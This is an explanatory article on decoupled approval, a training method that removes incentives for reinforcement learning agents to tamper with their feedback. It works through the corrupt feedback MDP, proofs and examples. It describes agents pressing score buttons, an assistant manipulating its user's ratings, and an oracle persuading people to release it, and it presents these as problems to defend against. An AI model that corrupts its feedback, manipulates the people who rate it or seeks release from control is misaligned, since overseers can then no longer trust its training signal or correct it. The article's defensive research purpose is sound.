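# Decoupled approval as a defense against feedback tampering in deep reinforcement learning

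## Why would a learning agent corrupt its own feedback?

Decoupled approval is a method for training reinforcement learning agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, executes one, and learns only from a supervisor's judgment of the other. This is meant to stop training from strengthening actions merely because they corrupt the feedback. The standard theory of reinforcement learning does not allow for this problem, so its cause needs explaining.

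### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP).

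*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery earns a reward of −3 because a person has to rescue the robot.

Recharging earns nothing in itself. It pays off only later, so training has to look past the next reward. What the agent maximizes is the expected *return*,

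$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as Murphy (2024) works out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now is worth 0.86. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. A can-collecting robot trained that way would never recharge, so long as waiting brought in even the occasional can.

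There are two main ways to use rewards to improve a policy. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. The agent samples an action, observes the return $G$ that follows, and applies the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the gradient is the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. Over many samples, actions with high returns become more probable and the rest become less so.

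*Q-learning* learns an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The policy then takes the action with the highest $Q$, apart from an occasional random action to explore.

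### The assumption that the reward is secure

Both methods assume that the feedback they receive is accurate, as the textbook theory allows. Sutton and Barto define the environment as everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. They place the computation of the reward there because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". A real system may not meet this requirement. Its reward might come from a program on a nearby computer or a person entering ratings, and both are parts of the environment that the agent's actions affect. In *REALab*, a companion paper that presents a simulated 3D test environment for this problem, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe secure access to feedback as an assumption of the standard formalism that may be unrealistic for agents that can influence the processes producing it.

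Uesato and colleagues illustrate the failure with an automated personal assistant. Its designers want it to be useful, so they have it regularly ask the user how satisfied they are, and they train it to maximize the expected answer. The assistant can get better answers by serving the user better or by changing the user. Over time, it may pick up behaviors that make the user more inclined to give high ratings, or that simplify the user's preferences so they are easy to satisfy. A policy-gradient update reinforces both kinds of behavior because it strengthens whatever preceded the high ratings.

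A learning agent can corrupt its feedback without scheming or wanting to deceive anyone. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) count an event as an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. Uesato and colleagues similarly distinguish the capability to tamper from the incentive to do so. They work on the incentive because a system too weak to tamper today may share its incentives with a more capable successor.

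*Tampering* is behavior by the agent that corrupts the process delivering feedback, so that the feedback received differs from the feedback given. This is different from a badly chosen reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, even though the score counter worked as programmed. The paper also describes a hypothetical house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, and in that case the feedback channel is broken.

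### The corrupt feedback MDP

Reasoning about tampering requires a formalism in which the reward sent can differ from the reward received. Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt reward MDP, a forerunner of this kind of formalism, in 2017. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The function leaves the reward unchanged in uncorrupted states, but in the example of a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, it returns the maximum reward there regardless of the true reward.

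Kumar and colleagues extended the idea to the *corrupt feedback MDP*, or CFMDP, in which the agent also asks questions. One step runs like this:

1. In state $S_t$ the agent chooses an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$ to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor answers with the *true feedback*, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The action moves the environment to a next state $S_{t+1}$.
4. The *corruption function* $c$ acts on the answer, and the learning algorithm receives the result, $c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$, as the *observed feedback*.

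The supervisor judges the query in the old state, but the learning algorithm receives the answer through the new state, after the action has taken effect. An action can therefore corrupt the supervisor's answer before the algorithm receives it.

A CFMDP is a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal D, \mathcal K, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$, where $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal A$, $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal K$ are the sets of states, actions, feedback values and queries, $p$ is the distribution of starting states, $f$ is the transition function, $r$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $c$ is the corruption function. The feedback function $\delta$ is not in the tuple because the designers choose it. If they let queries be actions and set $\delta = r$, they send ordinary rewards, but through a channel that the agent can affect. The reward function $r$ describes the intended task,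 and the designers ultimately use it to evaluate the agent, but the agent need not learn from it.

For the personal assistant, the state includes the user's moods and preferences, and the query is a question about satisfaction. The function $\delta$ represents the user's judgment before the assistant influenced them, and $c$ represents the effect of that influence on the rating the assistant receives. Somebody has to decide that the earlier preferences are the ones that count, because the formalism does not determine this. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced drafts of the two papers on the forum LessWrong, one commenter liked the approach but was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is".

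If $c$ can be anything, learning is hopeless. Everitt and colleagues proved this for the corrupt reward MDP with rewards between 0 and 1. For any world with true reward function $R$ and some corruption function, we can construct a second world in which the true reward is $1 - R$ and the corruption function first converts the reward back to $R$, then applies the first world's corruption function. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t - G$ in the second, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

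The theorem concerns regret, the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's. Over all possible worlds, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The house robot cannot avoid this bound by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because its data are consistent with a world where the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is sound.

Any positive result therefore needs some restriction on the corruption. The one that Uesato and colleagues adopt is *additive query-independent corruption*:

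$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s$$

Each state $s$ has a fixed offset $c_s$. Feedback that arrives in that state is the true feedback plus the offset, whichever action the query was about. The paper's example is a button that raises the agent's score. If the button adds 10, it adds 10 to both the feedback about pressing buttons and the feedback about making tea. The action the agent takes affects the offset only by leading to a state in which the button is down.

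This is a narrow class. The robot in the shower falls outside it, because a sensor stuck at its maximum adds more to a low reward than to a high one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic corruptions break the assumption, including any that depend on the question. They use it partly because it simplifies the analysis, and partly because even corruption this limited is enough to defeat standard training.

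### Approval, and why it needs no discounting

A CFMDP does not specify what kind of feedback the supervisor gives. Decoupled approval uses *approval*, where queries are actions and $\delta(s,a)$ is the supervisor's score for action $a$ in state $s$, higher for actions the supervisor prefers. Unlike a reward, the score already takes the action's long-term consequences into account. For example, the can-collecting robot gets a reward of zero for recharging, but a supervisor who knows that a charged robot will collect more cans can immediately score recharging above waiting.

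Approval scores only have to rank the actions correctly. Value advice, an older form of feedback, asks the supervisor for a numerical estimate of total discounted reward. A policy is *approval-optimal* if it maximizes expected approval in every state.

Because the score already accounts for future consequences, designers can train the agent with $\gamma = 0$. Under this *myopic optimization*, the agent chooses the action in each state with the highest expected feedback for that step alone. Adding in later approvals would count the same consequences twice. The supervisor, rather than the learning algorithm, must therefore supply the foresight. For their theorems, Uesato and colleagues assume a supervisor who knows the environment well enough that maximizing approval one step at a time also maximizes the true discounted return. This is a demanding requirement for a person, and the theorems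 do not show how to meet it.

Myopic optimization also removes part of the incentive to tamper. According to *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a later treatment of the same combination, an ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to control the present state and reward and all later ones, while a myopic agent has an incentive to control only the present state and the feedback for its present action. The myopic agent gains nothing from spending ten steps walking to a score button, unless the supervisor happens to approve of each step. But if the button is within reach, one action is enough to tamper, and *MONA* states explicitly that an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval remains within that single step.

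### What the agent ends up maximizing

The most direct way to train on approval is to ask about whatever the agent is doing, so that the query action is always the taken action, $K_t = A_t$. Uesato and colleagues call this Approval RL; *coupled approval* is a more descriptive name. Under additive query-independent corruption, the observed feedback is then

$$c(S_{t+1}, A_t, \delta(S_t, A_t)) = \delta(S_t, A_t) + c_{S_{t+1}}$$

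The learning algorithm treats this number as the reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a \big( \delta(s,a) + \mathbb E[c_{S_{t+1}} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a] \big)$$

The first term is what the designers wanted. The second is the average offset over the states that the action leads to, and it can differ between actions. The algorithm receives only the sum, so it cannot remove the second term.

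How much damage this does depends on the size of the offset. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest approval in state $s$, and let $a'$ be some other action whose next states have different probabilities. There must then be a state $s'$ that is more likely after $a'$ than after $a^*$. Call the difference in probability $D$, so that $D = f(s' \mid s, a') - f(s' \mid s, a^*) > 0$, and give $s'$ an offset of $L$, with no offset anywhere else. The inferior action $a'$ gains $DL$ on the corruption and loses $\delta(s,a^*) - \delta(s,a')$ on the approval. It comes out ahead when

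$$L > \frac{\delta(s,a^*) - \delta(s,a')}{D}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores answering the user's mail at 8 and tampering with the score button at 2. Tampering leaves the button down 90% of the time, and answering the mail does so by accident 10% of the time. Then $D = 0.8$ and the threshold is $6/0.8 = 7.5$. If the button adds 10 points, the observed feedback averages 11 for tampering and 9 for answering the mail, so training settles on tampering. If it adds only 5, the averages are 6.5 and 8.5, so training settles on answering the mail.

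Coupled approval fails only when the corruption is large compared with the differences in approval, but nothing in the training procedure keeps the corruption small. The supervisor could raise this threshold by giving tampering even lower approval, but that works only for the kinds of tampering the supervisor recognizes.

Kumar and colleagues argue in their announcement that a common reply to cases like this, that the agent did its job because it maximized its given reward function, typically assumes the wrong framing. The algorithm did find the best policy for the numbers it received, and one can always write down an ordinary MDP in which those corrupted numbers are the reward. But the reply uses "reward" both for the task the designers intended and for the signal that reached the algorithm, and so it blames the designers' choice of reward. In the mail example that choice was sound, since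 the supervisor's scores of 8 and 2 were right and the button altered them in transit. Scores from a more carefully written reward function would go through the same channel, and would help only if they made the intended behavior more rewarding than pressing the button.

The offset would raise the answer to any question by the same 10 points. But under coupled approval, the agent asks about pressing the button only when it takes that action, so pressing the button almost always gets the extra points and the agent hardly ever receives an uncorrupted judgment of it.

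## What does it mean to ask about one action and take another?

Under coupled approval, the supervisor's judgment of an action arrives only after that action has affected the feedback channel. One remedy is for the supervisor to judge each action before the agent executes it. Another is for the agent to ask about one action while taking an action that may well be different. Uesato and colleagues recommend the second remedy and use the first as an idealized scheme to explain it.

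### One step under three schemes

In the mail example, the true scores are 8 for answering the mail and 2 for tampering. The score button adds 10 points while it is down. If it starts in the up position, it will be down 90% of the time after tampering and 10% of the time after answering the mail.

Under coupled approval, the agent acts before the score for its action arrives, so the score of 2 for tampering usually reaches the algorithm as a 12.

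Under *human-in-the-loop approval*, the agent draws an action, sends the supervisor a text description of it, and waits for a score before acting. When the agent proposes tampering, the button has not yet been pressed, so the supervisor's score of 2 reaches the algorithm unchanged. The agent may then press the button, but this cannot change a score the algorithm already has. The supervisor could also veto proposals with low scores, though the protection does not depend on a veto.

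This scheme prevents an action from influencing its own evaluation, but it does not stop the agent from pressing the button. If the button is still down when the agent's next proposal reaches the supervisor, that proposal's score will be 10 points too high. But any other proposal in that state would gain the same 10 points, and a learner with $\gamma = 0$ gives the earlier press no credit for them.

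The drawback is that the agent has to wait at every step. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, agents took roughly 100 million steps in eight hours of training. A person who needed one second per proposal would take more than three years, working nonstop, to review that many.

Decoupled approval drops the waiting. One step runs as follows:

1. In state $s$ the agent draws a taken action $a$ and a query action $k$ from its policy, independently of each other.
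2. It executes $a$, and the environment moves to $s'$.
3. The supervisor scores $k$ as an action in $s$, whatever the agent actually did there.
4. The score passes through $s'$, so the algorithm receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
5. The algorithm adjusts the probability of $k$.

Suppose the policy currently picks mail and tampering equally often. Whichever action the agent asks about, it tampers half the time, so the button is down half the time. This adds 5 points on average to both answers.

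| Scheme | Action the supervisor judges | When the agent acts | Average feedback for mail | Average feedback for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled approval | The taken action | Before the feedback arrives | 9 | 11 |
| Human-in-the-loop approval | The proposed action | After the feedback arrives | 8 | 2 |
| Decoupled approval | A separate, independent draw | Before the feedback arrives | 13 | 7 |

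Both decoupled averages are wrong, but they differ by 6 points, just as the true scores do. If the agent tampered 80% of the time instead, the averages would rise to 15.4 and 9.4, and the difference would still be 6.

The two actions must be drawn independently, but they can be the same. A policy that answers the mail 95% of the time will draw the same action twice on about 90% of steps, and each of those steps looks just like coupled approval. Forcing the draws to differ would do harm. If the only two actions were answering the mail and tampering with a button that subtracts 10 points, the policy would tamper whenever it asked about mail, and mail would average −1. It would answer the mail whenever it asked about tampering, so tampering would average 1 and training would favor it.

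Independence also allows the supervisor to answer later. In the corrupt feedback MDP, the answer arrives with the next state, and the theorems cover only that case, but the reasoning extends to longer delays. An answer that comes an hour later passes through a state that depends on the taken action and everything the agent has done since, but not on the query action, provided that asking the question changes nothing. The policy will have changed by then, which is a separate problem for the learning algorithm. The supervisor still has to give just as many judgments, and it is harder to judge actions that may never have happened, but the agent no longer has to wait for each answer before acting.

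### Myopia and decoupling remove different incentives

Decoupled approval has two ingredients, and it is easy to credit one with the work of the other.

Myopic optimization removes the incentive to prepare for tampering because future rewards no longer propagate back to the current action, as David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025). Decoupling removes the remaining incentive to tamper within a single step, to the extent that the corruption is the same for every query.

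Uesato and colleagues think myopic optimization may be enough without decoupling in tasks where every opportunity to tamper lies far from the path of a good policy.

They doubt that myopia will be enough in real applications, because a supervisor can sensibly judge a large action such as "go to the kitchen" but hardly a single motor command. One large action can set off a long series of small ones, which may include everything needed to tamper. The larger the actions, the more tampering fits into a single step, and myopia offers no protection within a step.

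Decoupling without myopia makes little sense in this setup. Later feedback follows from the action the agent executed, so adding it to the score of the query action would only add noise. Ordinary rewards are also a poor fit, because a reward for an unexecuted action would leave out its later consequences, which the agent could not observe because they never happened. Feedback on a query must therefore already account for those consequences, as approval does.

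### Approval without execution

The idea of training on judgments of unexecuted actions goes back to 2014, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In a version that learns from examples, the overseer can rate any action at any past time, including actions the agent did not choose.

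Christiano argued that an agent's choice of action determines which action the overseer rates and may also change how the overseer rates things. An agent that maximizes its next reward responds to both effects, while an approval-directed agent is supposed to respond only to the first. In his example, taking action X makes the overseer raise all ratings by 0.2, but the overseer always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. A reward maximizer takes X, because X brings it a net gain of 0.1. An approval-directed agent takes Y, because Y has the higher rating whatever the agent believes about the overseer's state.

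This is a simple example of additive, query-independent corruption, which Uesato and colleagues assumed in their theorems six years later. The example works only because all the ratings shift by the same amount. It also concerns an agent that already has good estimates of the ratings, so it offers little guidance on how a learning algorithm should collect them. In particular, Christiano did not specify which unexecuted actions the overseer should rate.

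### Random checks and unread answers

Christiano also worked on reducing the human time that supervision takes. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he has a system flip a coin before each decision and consult a person only if it lands heads, which happens perhaps 0.001% of the time. At that rate, 100 million decisions would require about a thousand consultations. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. The person can therefore reply long after the system has acted, and can spend hours on a decision that it made in seconds.

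*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, treats the same procedure as a way to gather training data. People label a random subset of cases, chosen only after the learner has made its decision. A learner that cannot predict which cases will be chosen cannot behave well in those and badly in the rest. Ordinary training sets lack this guarantee because they may differ from later use in ways the learner can detect. Christiano expected the full procedure to be overkill in most cases, and valued it mainly as evidence that a robust solution with little overhead exists.

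Counterfactual oversight chooses which decisions to check independently of the decisions themselves, but a decision can still influence its own check. If a decision affects the person who later rates it, training on the rating can reinforce that effect. Christiano acknowledged a related limit: a system with the goal of removing people from its decision-making would have many opportunities to do so, and consulting them at random does not fundamentally change this.

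*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that deals with this gap for an *oracle*, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one answer would persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle and release would bring it the maximum reward, so an ordinary oracle would choose that answer.

The *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability an *erasure event* $E$ occurs. An automatic system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the truth to emerge, and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

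$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. An example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's best answer is then $\mathbb E[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that would secure its release earns nothing, because the oracle has already shut down with zero reward by the time anyone reads it.

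Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earn profits from 0 to 25. A published forecast is partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earns 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error on those fell to zero. It learned to forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast. Publishing that forecast raised the company's profit to 7.8, so the error on published forecasts never disappeared.

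That error is a drawback of the design, but the same formula also shows the benefit. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could forecast 10.5 for this company and be exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but it would be right because its forecast had changed the outcome.

A counterfactual oracle decouples the answers people read from the answers it learns from. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams this as two parallel worlds, with no arrow from the actual world to the oracle's reward. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) equates the design with a standard form of training, which makes it similar to Christiano's random checks. The counterfactual oracle adds the condition that nobody sees the answers used for training.

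The separation is stricter than any in decoupled approval, and it limits which questions an oracle can usefully answer. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment when the prediction is erased unread. People also must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The automatic scoring system must also be immune to manipulation. An agent that has to act at every step could not work like this, because it would learn only from steps that accomplished nothing.

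### Feedback about other states

The 2017 work on corrupt rewards also uses decoupling, but between states. Everitt and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning to each state being *self-observing*, meaning that the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower breaks the reward sensor, the robot always uses a broken sensor to measure the value of showering, and nothing it observes in other states can correct the measurement.

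An agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt can still do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues proved this for an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward, even when the number of corrupt states is limited and the environment has plenty of good ones. The agent may settle on a state that looks best because it is corrupt.

Their remedy is *decoupled feedback*. An agent in state $s$ receives a pair $\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle$, where $s'$ is a randomly sampled state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward of $s'$ as it appears from $s$. The second entry is blank if $s'$ cannot be observed from $s$. The agent can therefore receive feedback about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot can ask a person in the kitchen about showering, while its sensor is still dry.

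This does not escape the theorem that arbitrary corruption makes learning impossible. An agent with decoupled feedback still cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same consistent way. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most $q$ states outside a known safe set are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward, and its average regret per step goes to zero, if every state $s'$ meets at least one of two conditions:

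- the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from some safe state, or
- it can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

The second condition is a majority vote. If at most $q$ observers are corrupt and there are more than $2q$ in total, honest observers outnumber corrupt ones.

When observations agree, the agent can sometimes identify the true rewards from fewer observations. In an example from the paper, there are two states, at most one of them is corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1. Observed from either state, the first state has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. The agent can be certain these rewards are correct, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would observe each state's reward only from that state, seeing 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It could rule out only one of the four possible reward pairs, the one in which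 both observations are wrong.

Some sources of feedback meet these conditions more easily than others. People can give the agent a careful evaluation when it is back in the laboratory, which may serve as a safe state. Written stories about good and bad behavior are available almost anywhere, so there may be enough of them for a majority. Inferring rewards from a person's behavior is less secure, because each action gives information only about states that can be reached from where the person took it. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if nothing is corrupt.

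The 2017 and 2020 results rest on different assumptions, neither of which implies the other. Everitt and colleagues allow a corrupt state to distort feedback in any way, but they need either a majority of sound observers or one known to be safe. Uesato and colleagues allow every state to be corrupt and need no safe state, but they require each state to shift all its feedback by the same amount.

*Current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues analyzed in 2021, fits models of the environment and the reward function to data. It then trains the policy only inside those models, where the policy's actions cannot affect the real reward function. This method needs an accurate model of the environment to foresee the consequences of actions, whereas decoupled approval relies on the supervisor to foresee them.

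### What the 2020 paper added

Sampling states at random uses a supervisor's time poorly, because a competent agent will never enter most of the possible states in a large 3D environment. Uesato and colleagues keep the query in the agent's current state and decouple only the action. They also settle how to choose the query action, which approval-direction had left open, by drawing it from the same policy as the taken action, though the two draws can differ in how often they explore at random. The supervisor therefore gives feedback on situations the agent actually meets and actions it is likely to take, and the queries change as the policy improves.

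Using the same policy for both draws also keeps the algorithm close to the standard one. In the policy-gradient version, DA-PG, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\tilde d$ is the observed feedback on the query action $k$. If we set $k = a$ instead of drawing it separately, we get back the ordinary policy gradient trained on approval. The whole difference is one extra sample from a policy that the agent has already computed.

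Uesato and colleagues could therefore build their agents on two established deep learning algorithms, PPO for policy gradients and R2D2 for Q-learning. They set the discount factor to zero, sampled the extra action, and sent it to the approver through a query register, an object in the simulated world that carries the agent's question. The Q-learning version, DA-QL, needs one more change because it updates its estimate for an action only when it asks about that action, and it asks about some actions far more often than others.

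## Why does the corruption cancel out?

Decoupled approval leaves the corruption in the feedback. In the mail example, both averages were 5 points too high, but the difference between them was unchanged, so training still favored the right action. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is likewise correct for any policy and any size of offset, as long as the corruption is additive and query-independent. Their short proof also shows the step at which coupled approval fails.

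### The algorithm

DA-PG, the policy-gradient version, starts with parameters $\theta_0 = 0$ and repeats the decoupled step from the mail example. In symbols, it observes $s$, draws $a$ and $k$ independently from $\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid s)$, executes $a$, and receives the next state $s' \sim f(\cdot \mid s, a)$ along with the observed feedback $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$. It then sets

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(k \mid s)$$

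The gradient contains $k$ but not the taken action $a$, so $a$ can affect this update only through the offset $c_{s'}$ added to the feedback in the new state.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $k$ more probable. Statisticians call it the *score function*, a name unrelated to the supervisor's scores.

### The proof

Proposition 7 of the paper compares DA-PG with an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval in an uncorrupted world. The two worlds have the same states, actions and transitions. In any state, for any policy, the expected updates are equal:

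$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Under additive query-independent corruption, $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, so the left side splits in two:

$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb E\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

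The term with $\delta$ already equals the right side, because $k$ and $a$ come from the same distribution and the two expressions differ only in which letter they use. We still need to show that the term with $c_{s'}$ is zero, which takes two facts.

One is independence. Given $s$, the query action is independent of the taken action. The next state depends only on $s$ and $a$, so the offset is independent of $k$ too. The expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, which gives

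$$\mathbb E[c_{s'}] \; \mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The other fact is that the expected score function is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities must sum to one, so a policy cannot make every action more probable at once. If every query receives the same extra 10 points, the pushes toward the different actions cancel on average. The size of the average offset doesn't matter, because it multiplies a term that averages to zero.

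Under coupled approval the expected score function is still zero, but independence fails, because $k = a$ and the offset depends on $a$. The leftover term is then

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \mathbb E[c_{s'} \mid s, a] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E[c_{s'} \mid s]$$

This is the gradient of the expected offset. Coupled approval climbs true approval and corruption together, and if the corruption is steeper it wins.

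This result is easier to understand if the policy gradient is written as a covariance between the reward and the score function, as Han and Hu (2026) do in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. An action gains probability to the extent that feedback is higher than average when the update is about that action. Tampering raises the feedback on steps when the agent *takes* the tampering action. Under decoupled approval, the agent is no more likely to *ask* about tampering on those steps than on any others.

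The corruption cancels as long as the taken action $a$ is independent of the query action $k$ given the state, even if the two come from different policies. The proposition has to condition on the current parameters because, over a whole training run, the two actions are correlated, since both follow the policy as it changes. This correlation is harmless for the expected DA-PG update, because the expected score function is zero at every step regardless of what came before, but it is why the Q-learning version needs a correction.

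### Two actions and one parameter

The smallest example in the paper has two states and two actions, each leading to its own state. The intended action has approval 1, and tampering has approval 0. Feedback received in the state after tampering is 10 points too high. Uesato and colleagues report simulated runs of this example. The calculations below are not from the paper, but they can be checked by hand.

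Let $p$ be the probability of tampering, controlled by a single parameter $z$ (a *logit*) through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A positive update to $z$ therefore makes tampering more likely. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for the tampering action and $-p$ for the intended one.

Under coupled approval, the agent tampers with probability $p$ and observes 10. Otherwise it takes the intended action and observes 1. The expected update, leaving out the step size, is

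$$p \cdot 10 \cdot (1-p) \;+\; (1-p)\cdot 1 \cdot (-p) = 9p(1-p)$$

Under decoupled approval, the offset averages $10p$ whichever action the agent asks about, so the expected update is

$$p \,(0 + 10p)(1-p) \;+\; (1-p)(1+10p)(-p) = -p(1-p)$$

The terms containing $10p$ cancel, so the result is the same as for training without corruption. At $p = 0.5$, the expected update is $+2.25$ under coupled approval, so the policy learns to tamper, and $-0.25$ under decoupled approval, so it learns not to.

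In the simulations, Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting values, with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. DA-PG favored the intended action more than 80% of the time in 95 of its runs, while coupled approval never did. They attribute the failures of DA-PG to very unfavorable starting values, which left too little exploration for the agent to learn. The factor $p(1-p)$ accounts for this. At $p = 0.999$, the agent asks about the intended action once in a thousand steps, and the expected update is about $-0.001$, which has the right sign but is tiny.

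### The price is noise

An update can be right on average and still be a poor guide on any single step. At $p = 0.5$ the four combinations of query and taken action are equally likely, and they give very different updates:

| Query action | Taken action | Observed feedback | Update | Update with baseline 5.5 | Update with next-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 | +2.25 | −0.25 |
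| Tampering | Intended | 0 | 0 | −2.75 | −0.25 |
| Intended | Tampering | 11 | −5.5 | −2.75 | −0.25 |
| Intended | Intended | 1 | −0.5 | +2.25 | −0.25 |
| **Mean** | | 5.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Standard deviation** | | | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0 |

Without corruption, the update would be 0 or $-0.5$, with the same mean of $-0.25$ but a standard deviation of only 0.25. Corruption makes the standard deviation about fifteen times larger.

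This takes a lot of the supervisor's time. For the average update to lie two standard errors below zero, a learner needs about 4 judgments without corruption and about 880 with it. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the offset, so a button worth 100 points would raise it to about 81,000. Simulated approvers can make that many judgments, but a person who has to think about each one probably can't.

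The usual remedy in policy-gradient methods is a *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the feedback before each update. Han and Hu state that for this to be safe, the baseline must be independent, given the situation, of the action that the update is about. It then cancels for the same reason as the offset.

Subtracting the average observed feedback, 5.5, lowers the standard deviation only from 3.7 to 2.5. Half of the updates still push toward tampering by 2.25 each, and training makes progress only because the other half push away from it by 2.75 each.

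No constant baseline does better than the average feedback at $p = 0.5$, but the average is not always the best choice. Han and Hu's formula for the minimum-variance baseline weights each feedback value in proportion to the squared size of its score function, so rare queries count for more. In this example, the best constant is $11p$. At $p = 0.9$, it is 9.9, while the average feedback is 9.1. Even with the best constant, the standard deviation is $10p(1-p)$, ten times the size of the signal at every value of $p$.

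A baseline that depends on the *next* state does far better. Suppose the algorithm subtracts the average feedback that arrives in each state, which at $p=0.5$ is 10.5 in the state after tampering and 0.5 in the other. The offset disappears from every single update instead of only from the average, and all four updates come out at exactly $-0.25$. (At other values of $p$ some noise remains, but only as much as uncorrupted approval training would have with an average-approval baseline.)

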